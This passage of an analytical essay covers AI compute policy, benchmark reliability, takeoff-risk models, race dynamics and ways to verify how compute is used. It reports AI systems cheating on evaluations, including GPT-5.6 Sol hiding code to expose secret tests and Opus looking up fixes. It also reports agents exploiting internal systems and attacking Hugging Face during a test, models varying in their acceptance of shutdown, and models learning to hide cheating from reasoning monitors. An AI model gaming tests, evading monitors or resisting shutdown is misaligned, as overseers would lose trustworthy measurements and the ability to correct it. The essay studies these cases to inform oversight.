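The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked the model for more or less reasoning, which tests its effect fairly directly. They also had the model answer each question five times and compared the short attempts with the long ones. The second method produced the most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek's R1 with five distractions. But an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, so this comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors.

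Longer reasoning did no such harm on standard arithmetic tests, and newer models may no longer have some of these faults. The study is good evidence that harmful returns to run-time compute exist, but gives little indication of how common they are in ordinary use. The safety results were also mixed. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%.

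### What cheating does to the measurements

When models cheat on the tests that measure them, outsiders can no longer tell how much the extra compute achieved. METR (2026) ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

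| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

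METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This conclusion is probably right, but cheating may have affected those scores too. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

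Later events weaken METR's argument that there was some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved, because a developer that notices this kind of cheating would probably notice worse. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it. Later that month, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that METR's investigators concluded the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

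Some tests are unreliable even when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, was once the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation after an audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

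The tasks came from real projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many were too strict, too vague or misleading. An independent auditor quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests rejected any program that didn't use the same class names as the original.

By either audit, a model should score at most about 70% to 85% without cheating or lucky guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 87.1%. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that 63% of Opus's successful solutions came from looking up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell to 73.0%.

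So Opus had looked up the answers to about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up. If the audited attempts were typical, it could solve about three quarters of the tasks it had cheated on unaided. The amount of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how much the score overstated its ability.

Faulty tasks do more damage when developers train on them. If a wrong test rejects correct programs, a model can earn reward only by guessing or cheating. Jose and Stastny created that situation deliberately, but a developer could create it by accident if it buys tasks in bulk without checking them.

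### Where better checks exist

The usual reply to all this is that developers can improve the graders. Better graders do move the peak outward, and for some tasks they nearly remove it. How much room that gives depends on the task:

| Task | Available check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formally stated theorem | Software verifies every step | The statement may not say what people meant |
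| Making a program faster | Time it and compare its outputs with the original's | It may fail on inputs that nobody tried |
| Fixing or writing software | Hidden tests | Tests may be wrong, incomplete or leaked |
| Forecasting | Wait for the outcome | Results may take years |
| Giving advice, judging research ideas | Ratings by people or models | Raters can prefer what only looks right |

In the first row, a developer can optimise about as hard as it likes. A correct proof checker won't accept a false proof however many a model generates, so more compute yields either more valid proofs or no gain. In the last row, the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found for learned reward models applies, and few people have the time and skill to check the work.

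Hidden tests fall in between. They catch a model that has fitted its program to the visible tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed that an able model may find the hidden ones. Developers can also make hidden tests less reliable by using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions and a hidden test that measures each with a typical random error of one percentage point. The version with the best score will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. If the developer keeps choosing versions this way, the hidden test becomes another proxy score.

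The same can happen to a check on the model's written reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch plans to cheat. But Rogero reports that when developers feed the monitor's verdicts back into training, models can learn to hide the plan and cheat anyway. METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the written reasoning among the company's good safety practices. A developer that leaves the monitor out of training gives up some pressure against cheating, but can still use the monitor to find out whether the model cheats.

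## Capability research, safety research and competition for the same compute

Extra compute can do harm even when everything works as the developer intended. Suppose three developers with equal chances compete for a market worth $900 billion. Giving one of them more chips raises its chance of winning to 40%. The faster race also raises the chance of a catastrophe, in which nobody collects anything, from 10% to 12%. The favoured developer's expected winnings rise from $270 billion to about $317 billion, while each rival's fall to about $238 billion. The public's risk of catastrophe rises by two percentage points, and it receives no share of the winnings.

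Whether extra compute raises the risk depends on how much it speeds up capability research and how much it speeds up safety research.

### A model with three shares

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and it ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and gets through the period in 18 months. Capability advances at this rate:

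pace = φ × (x × K)^½

K is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ is the research productivity of the current model, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The exponent of one half is an elasticity, so 1% more research compute raises the pace by about 0.5%.

Halving the research share slows research to about 71% of its former speed (a factor of √½). The developer finishes only 4.1 months late, because it reaches the later stages when it has more compute. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

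The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the risk has two sources. One is having a capable model in use, which adds risk every month. The other is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk for each unit of capability gained, however long the training takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly risk = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

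Here h is the risk per month at the current level of capability, and k is the risk per unit of capability gained. With 5% of compute in safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts every later risk to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns from studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so doubling that share speeds up the total growth by only about a fifth.

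Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level.

Under the same formulas, doubling the developer's compute throughout while keeping the same shares would shorten the period from 18 months to about 14 and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 82%. A starting probability of 25% would rise to about 30%.

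This happens because safety learning in the model depends on its share of compute, while capability research depends on the amount it gets. If doubling the compute also made safety learning a fifth faster, the probability would stay at about 75%. So whether extra compute does harm in this model depends on how much it speeds up safety research, which nobody has measured.

### Taking the compute from customers

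Gan's main policy moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research with its 50% share. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the safety share is constant over time, this transfer raises it from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51% without customers losing any more. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the later risk, and because customers lose less by it when compute is scarce and the models are relatively weak. Waiting could be better if safety research became much more productive as AI models improved,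 but in Gan's model its productivity would have to rise at least 3.2-fold over the period to reverse the schedule.

If the risk starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the policy cuts cumulative risk (the monthly risks added up over the whole period) by about half.

These probabilities rest on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example judged that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the 75% to 40%. Gan treated that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and fitted the productivity of safety research to it. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of only 5% to 10%. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In one variant where the danger continues afterwards, a policy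 of the same cost leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

### When capability research should pay

Safety researchers could instead get their chips from capability research. Moving a point of compute from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than moving one from customers, because slower capability progress also gives knowledge more time to accumulate. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when the period ends.

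That second loss depends on whether customers could use the released compute. Gan compares the sources at the point where safety research already has 14.8% of compute:

| Source of a little more safety compute | Risk removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the released compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

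Taking compute from capability research loses less if customers end up with under 63.5% of all compute after the period ends. Customers would have 95% in the second row and 45% in the third.

The answer also depends on capability research's share of compute. Once that share exceeds 64%, trimming it causes so little delay that capability research is the better source of compute in every case. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose paying customers use at most 27% of its compute, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research there. But the other 73% includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

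Gan's conclusion also depends on how customers value services. If the value of each extra unit of service falls more slowly than Gan assumes, taking compute from customers can sacrifice less value, even when they couldn't use anything that research releases.

### Why rivals spend too much on speed

A developer that slows down may lose its market to one that doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds this risk to the same model. Three laboratories choose how much compute to put into capability research. The market leader wins a prize, finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning it, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three laboratories.

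Each laboratory has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. It bears only a third of the industry's losses from the risk it adds. It also gains when it uses a head start to win the prize from a rival, although the industry gains nothing from that.

These incentives strongly affect when a laboratory will accept a month's delay. Under a common rule chosen for their joint profit, the laboratories accept the delay if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 0.083, which is 33 times as much.

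| Case | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
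| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability research, the first row can't confirm that competition drives real developers. The research share of 0.06% is also far from anything a company would choose. The direction of the result is more useful than the exact figures. Even the common rule counts only the laboratories' own losses, so a rule that also counted everyone else's would give them still more reason to avoid risk.

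Economists disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources. They find that as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

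In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found the opposite, that additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless competitor determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. A funder therefore can't assume that backing a new entrant makes the race more dangerous, or that merging two developers makes it safer.

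Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release a product too early or too late. Firms release too early when being first pays well, especially if their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long so they can learn from the mistakes of a rival that goes first.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on whether they were behind and on what their opponents did. The race was short and simplified, and the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance. If the pattern holds for companies, helping the leader pull further ahead could make the others more careless.

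### Subsidies to one rival or to all

In Gan's race model, a laboratory that received a subsidy doubling its compute would halve the share it uses for research and advance at the same pace as before, because that pace was already the best one for it. It would use the extra chips to serve customers, and the risk would stay the same. This holds whether one laboratory or all three receive the subsidy, as long as a shortage of chips isn't what limits their speed.

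With four or five laboratories, the supply of chips limits how fast they can go, because each already puts all the compute it can into research. More chips would speed them all up. Developers in late 2026 say they are short of compute, so this case may be closer to reality, even though the shares of compute that go to research in it are not.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that resources are scarce. Giving every firm more resources always brings forward the arrival of human-level AI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, each expects to profit from the technology, and extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. When there are so many firms that each expects to lose by racing, extra resources can raise the risk. The same grant could therefore reduce risk in an industry with, for example, two firms and increase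 it in one with six.

A very large subsidy to one developer could also make the race safer. If that developer got so far ahead that nobody could catch it, it could devote substantial resources to safety and still win. A smaller subsidy might only bring it level with the leader and intensify the race. The plan also relies on the favoured developer using its lead to work on safety, so the funder would need a way to verify how it used the compute.

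A funder could instead pay only for safety, but racing developers may respond by speeding up. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%. By the same formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept their research share at 50%, so their response undoes roughly a quarter of the benefit.

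*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with two firms that can change speed at any time. When neither firm is ahead, they can agree to wait if their models are only slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle. If the models are far more capable than that, both firms race. Racing remains possible even if safety methods can improve almost as fast as models. Funding safety research early, before models get far ahead of safety methods, may therefore help more than funding it later.

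The models also differ on whether one developer can lead by example. UChicago News reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down if one firm credibly commits to more caution, and a public project that puts safety first also makes private firms more careful. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize relative to what each laboratory keeps if it loses. With three laboratories, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times that amount. When one of the three cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Risk then falls to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

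### The case for speed

Slowing down has drawbacks even if it works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a policy that does safety research first and then follows the usual development path. In one version, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If those services include medical research, some people will die before it arrives.

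Slowing down can also increase the risk. According to Gan's summary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is risky. Suppose a technology carries a 1% risk of disaster each month until a better one replaces it. The total risk is about 21% if the replacement takes two years and about 11% if it takes one. Any risk from introducing the replacement is the same in both cases.

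In Gan's model, the argument for speed holds if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed. Slowing capability research then adds more risk through longer exposure than it removes through extra learning. If safety research taught developers nothing, any permanent cut in the research share would increase the risk, though an early pause might not, because the developer would restart with more compute and pass through the dangerous levels faster. People can therefore accept the danger and still favour speed if they believe that safety researchers wouldn't make good use of the extra time.

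They can also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn anything useful. A method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, and some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. According to Gan, Dario Amodei thinks that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. This is a good argument against stopping before powerful models exist, but a weaker one for training the next model immediately, because researchers can keep learning from a frontier model while capability research pauses.

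Growth in compute also reduces the share that a delayed research programme needs. If compute quadruples each year, a developer that starts a year late can run the original programme with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The rest is available for safety research or customers, and the developer finishes exactly one year late.

The strongest political argument for speed is that a country may need a lead before it can risk being cautious. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. More compute for its developers now could lengthen that lead, and the government could use the extra months for safety later. But the argument fails if the country's own developers use up the lead first by competing with each other.

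### If only the United States slowed down

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk discussed how slower American development would affect the gap with China. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind released American models. The author thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while.

China stays close to the United States in large part by following it. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, a method called distillation. They also copy published ideas, buy training tasks after the price has fallen, and may benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another.

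ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to estimate how much Chinese AI developers gain from the work of the American leaders. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, seems to cut that lead by about 6.5 months. Without any benefit from the leaders' work, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind.

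If America slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk considers two ways this might happen:

- **Limits on compute or research methods.** These would cost the United States a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so at 13 months for all four, giving up half of the compute would cost a little over three months.
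- **Longer safety testing before release.** This would roughly preserve the true gap and might widen it. If American companies held each model back for six more months, China would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Capability would keep growing inside the American laboratories, so this does nothing about the risks that arise there.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate. That is plausible for modest slowdowns, but the estimates behind it are rough. Converting compute to months assumes that past trends continue, and there is little evidence on distillation.

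The result could also change if American developers stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Without copying, the American lead would grow, but Chinese developers would no longer slow down when American developers did, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a full month.

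Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a similar case for a follower six months behind. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. Gan derived that share from the AI Futures Project's judgement about the catch-up time, so it doesn't confirm ChinaTalk's estimate. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

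The 12 months also shrink as the follower's compute grows. If both countries paused for two years and the follower then resumed in secret, it would need less than six months to reach the leader's level.

Some domestic rules can increase global risk even though they make the country's own developers safer. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk has this effect when the rival keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff period, so the follower catches up when both have very dangerous models. Rules that spread the same caution over the whole period avoid some of this added risk.

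### How much more safety research can use

Safety research also has an absorptive capacity. If more money goes into it than researchers can use, the rest may buy weak studies or bid up salaries. Gan's formulas for safety learning show how quickly returns to compute could fall:

| Safety research's share of compute | Speed of learning | Time to halve later risks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1× | 8.0 months |
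| 10% | 1.2× | 6.7 months |
| 20% | 1.5× | 5.4 months |
| 50% | 2.1× | 3.9 months |
| 100% | 2.7× | 2.9 months |

The first five extra points speed up learning by 21%, while the last 50 add about 7% of the original rate for every five points. Nobody has measured the real curve, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk.

Anthropic estimated, from labels it described as best-effort, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, the company spent roughly $350 million on safety compute in the first half of the year. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6% to a third would cost about $1.6 billion more over six months. By Gan's formula, the increase would speed up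 learning by about two thirds.

Some safety teams could have used more compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The need for compute varies greatly between projects. Jose and Stastny used a small set of programming problems and an open model to study how cheating spreads, while Anthropic's larger experiment used a model the size of its Opus models. A funder could pay for many studies like Jose and Stastny's before the supply of chips limited the work. For studies like Anthropic's, researchers need a frontier developer's compute and its permission to use the model.

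Experienced people may be scarcer than compute or money. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety worldwide, about 600 of them in technical research. Another $1 billion a year would be about $1.7 million for each technical researcher. They could easily spend that on compute, but a funder who spent it on hiring would mostly move people between employers until new researchers had trained. As the doubling of the NIH budget showed, newcomers also need funding that outlasts the boom that attracted them.

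Developers hope that AI will make up for the shortage of human safety researchers. OpenAI planned for its superalignment team to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human one, and to use large amounts of compute to run many copies. If that worked, developers could use compute to add researchers as well as to run experiments, and safety research could use far more money.

Checking the results would then be the bottleneck, because automated tests help less with safety research than with code. Safety researchers often want to know whether a method will still work on a more capable model that nobody has built yet, and no test can settle that in advance. The automated researcher may also be unsafe, like the models that sabotaged safety research in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

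A funder could test automated safety researchers before paying for thousands of them. Human experts would train some models to have hidden faults, mix them with sound ones, and have the automated researchers identify the faulty models and explain what is wrong with them. Their success rate and number of false alarms would show how much of their work people still have to check. If they found most of the planted faults in models stronger than themselves, more compute would probably produce useful safety research. If they missed them, more copies would mainly produce falsely reassuring reports.

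## Verifying how compute and money are used

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised compute to its superalignment team. Developers rarely make public commitments about how they will use their chips, and nobody outside OpenAI could check this one. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting the 20% of compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as an example of a leading company falling short of a commitment to invest in safety.

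The promise was also too vague to check. Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether 20% of the 2023 compute over four years meant the full 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Even the full 20% every year would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute as the company's total grew. If that total grew fourfold a year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the company's compute after one year, 1.25% after two and 0.3% after three.

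The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 had a similar weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric covering the eight commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

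A zero means that a company had published nothing to show that it protected its weights, though it may have protected them. The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies have disclosed than of what they have done.

To verify how a developer uses its compute, an outsider has to establish four things, each harder than the one before: whether the chips exist, whether they are running, whether they are used to train models or to serve customers, and whether the research run on them is for safety or capability.

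### Do the chips exist?

A financial auditor picks a sample of payments, matches each one to a contract and an invoice, and asks the supplier to confirm it. This method is well established, but it shows only what the developer paid for. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that Anthropic's largely audited filing doesn't disclose how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. Without those figures, an outsider can't compare Anthropic's spending with what each supplier delivered.

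OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so their cloud suppliers have records of how many chips each account had and for how long. An auditor can collect these records from every supplier and compare the total with the developer's own figure. The comparison fails if the auditor doesn't know about one of the suppliers. Some suppliers also own shares in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, so they aren't neutral. Google DeepMind gets its chips from its parent company, so the auditor has no independent supplier to ask.

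Inspectors can also check chips in person. If a developer claims to have 100,000 chips but 5% of them don't exist, checking the serial numbers of 60 chips picked at random from the developer's list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Finding chips that aren't on the list is much harder, because inspectors would have to search everywhere else. Satellite images and electricity records help with large sites but less with small ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small sites matter too. A government that limits compute has a harder task than a funder who pays for chips, because it needs to rule out hidden chips, while the funder mostly needs to check that no listed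 chips are missing.

### Are they running?

A busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one, so a data centre's electricity meter shows roughly how much of the centre is in use, but not whether the work is useful.

Compute accounting goes further by trying to explain every chip-hour. Take 100,000 chips over two weeks:

1. The auditor multiplies the chips by the hours, which gives 33.6 million chip-hours.
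2. The developer's job records account for 30 million of them.
3. Power readings suggest that chips stood idle for another 2.3 million.
4. That leaves 1.3 million unexplained, enough to keep nearly 4,000 chips busy for the whole two weeks.

Much of the data needed to verify compute use already exists. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies log their compute use by project and that the big cloud providers supply tools for it. CSET argues for a common standard because companies' figures can't be compared if they count differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute used to produce the final version of a system, including preliminary runs. Under that rule, a developer that uses two million chip-hours on preliminary runs and one million on the final run would report three million.

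The job records may overstate how much compute a job needed. A developer could tune a model's software as thoroughly as China Telecom's engineers did, log the hours the untuned version would have taken, and use the 60% to 77% of those hours it saved for something else. The power readings would look right because the chips would be busy the whole time. To catch this, an auditor would need to estimate how fast the job could run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

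### Training or serving?

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange updates at regular intervals, whereas the load from serving customers depends on when they send requests. The two workloads therefore draw electricity in different patterns, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used to tell them apart.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip, using a sensor looped around the supply cable. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work, in this case serving a model or standing idle, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip switched back and forth between serving and hidden training, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

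It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor for a large data centre would have to combine readings from many chips, which may work well because real training keeps many chips busy at the same time.

The more serious weakness is in the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor gave false alarms during nearly all idle time, so the omission would be obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training and give no false alarms. An auditor would have to supervise the recording closely.

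Three other methods give more detail about the work itself.

**Network monitoring** copies data as it passes between chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system meant to be installed quickly in existing data centres. In a discussion of the paper, its author suggests treating each cluster as an island whose incoming and outgoing traffic the operator must fully explain. Devices would copy traffic from randomly chosen optical links, and the operator couldn't predict which link or when. The auditor would then check whether the copied data fit the declared job.

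**Re-running sampled work** tests the operator's account of a job. During a training run, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used next. The auditor picks stretches of the run at random, repeats them on a separate trusted cluster, and checks that each ends with the same parameters. If a tenth of the stretches were false, repeating 30 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The parameters rarely match exactly, though, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences, which may let a developer conceal cheating. Re-running also can't detect work that the developer left out, so Baker and colleagues pair it with power readings that show whether the declared work accounts for the total.

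In **chip-based reporting**, security features built into the chip allow only approved software to start, then sign a statement of which program the chip loaded, using a key that the operator can't copy. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the auditor has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and some existing chips may be too insecure to use.

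Anthropic and its collaborators have built a tool for the narrower task of proving that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, and the software can then prove that a reply came from a model with those parameters. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as writing the reply, so proving every reply is impractical. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add about 0.7% to compute use. If a provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 300 proofs of randomly chosen replies would very probably expose it. The auditor has to choose the replies after the model has written them, so that the provider can't use the promised model only for the replies that will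 be checked.

Even a reliable way to tell training from serving would miss some AI development. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into having the model attempt problems, which looks a lot like serving customers. In-house coding agents also use finished models, but they do research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes another loophole, in which a publicly sold model does AI research and the company brings the results back in-house. A company could also use a rival's model for its research. An auditor needs customer records as well as physical measurements to catch these cases.

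A ban on all training is easier to check than a partial ban, because the auditor doesn't have to decide which training is allowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes such a ban as one option for a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use all their compute to run models.

### Safety or capability?

Suppose a team suspects that its coding model cheats on tests. The team uses 100,000 chip-hours to train a new version with repaired tests, and cheating falls from 30% of attempts to 5%, which is a safety result. The new version also writes more working programs, so the company uses the repaired tests for its next product.

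Sensors, network traffic and chip reports would give the same readings whether the team called the work safety research or product development. The records would show the code, the data and the hours, but the purpose depends partly on what the team meant to learn and what the company does with the result, which it may not decide until months later.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) deals with this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Its example company puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into other research. If 8 of those 64 points were mixed work like the coding experiment, the company would report 6% of its research compute as non-capability work under this rule, or 18% if it counted the mixed work as non-capability work.

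The strict rule is sensible for limiting capability research, because a company can't get round the limit by relabelling its projects. It is less suitable for a funder who wants to increase safety research, since some of the most useful safety work also improves models. A company judged on this figure might replace such work with projects that have no use in a product. The remaining 4% may also include research that has nothing to do with safety.

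Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to evade it. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, that is accurate enough to confirm a cut in capability research from 64% to 20%, but not to confirm a rise in the safety share from 4% to 8%. Funders who care about the safety share therefore need more precise verification than a slowdown agreement does.

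Auditors could learn more by interviewing the researchers on a random sample of projects, asking what each experiment was meant to find out, and checking six months later where the code and data had ended up. This would still involve judgement, but a company that wanted to mislead the auditors would have to get many researchers to tell the same false story.

Even if compute were labeled perfectly, a developer could use a grant to replace its own safety work. Suppose a developer already uses five million chip-hours a year for safety, and a foundation pays for another million. The developer then moves a million of its own hours to capability research. The records correctly show that the foundation's hours went to safety, but the total for safety is still five million. To detect this, the funder has to verify the developer's whole allocation before and after the grant, and even then can only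 estimate what the developer would have done without the money.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group governments' options for verification into six layers: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Their RAND working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, concerns the use of thousands of chips for months at a time.

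| Method | What it helps to establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Chips exist | In use |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips exist and someone rents them | Records exist, but no common standard |
| Inspection | Chips exist and are running | Possible now, if the owner agrees |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | All four points | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Power and current sensors | Running, training or serving | Promising small tests; need tamper-proof equipment |
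| Network taps | Training or serving | Taps and analysis need development |
| Re-running sampled work | Training or serving | Needs trusted clusters and defences against forged data |
| Chip-based reporting | Training or serving | Some features are common; a secure system may need new chips |

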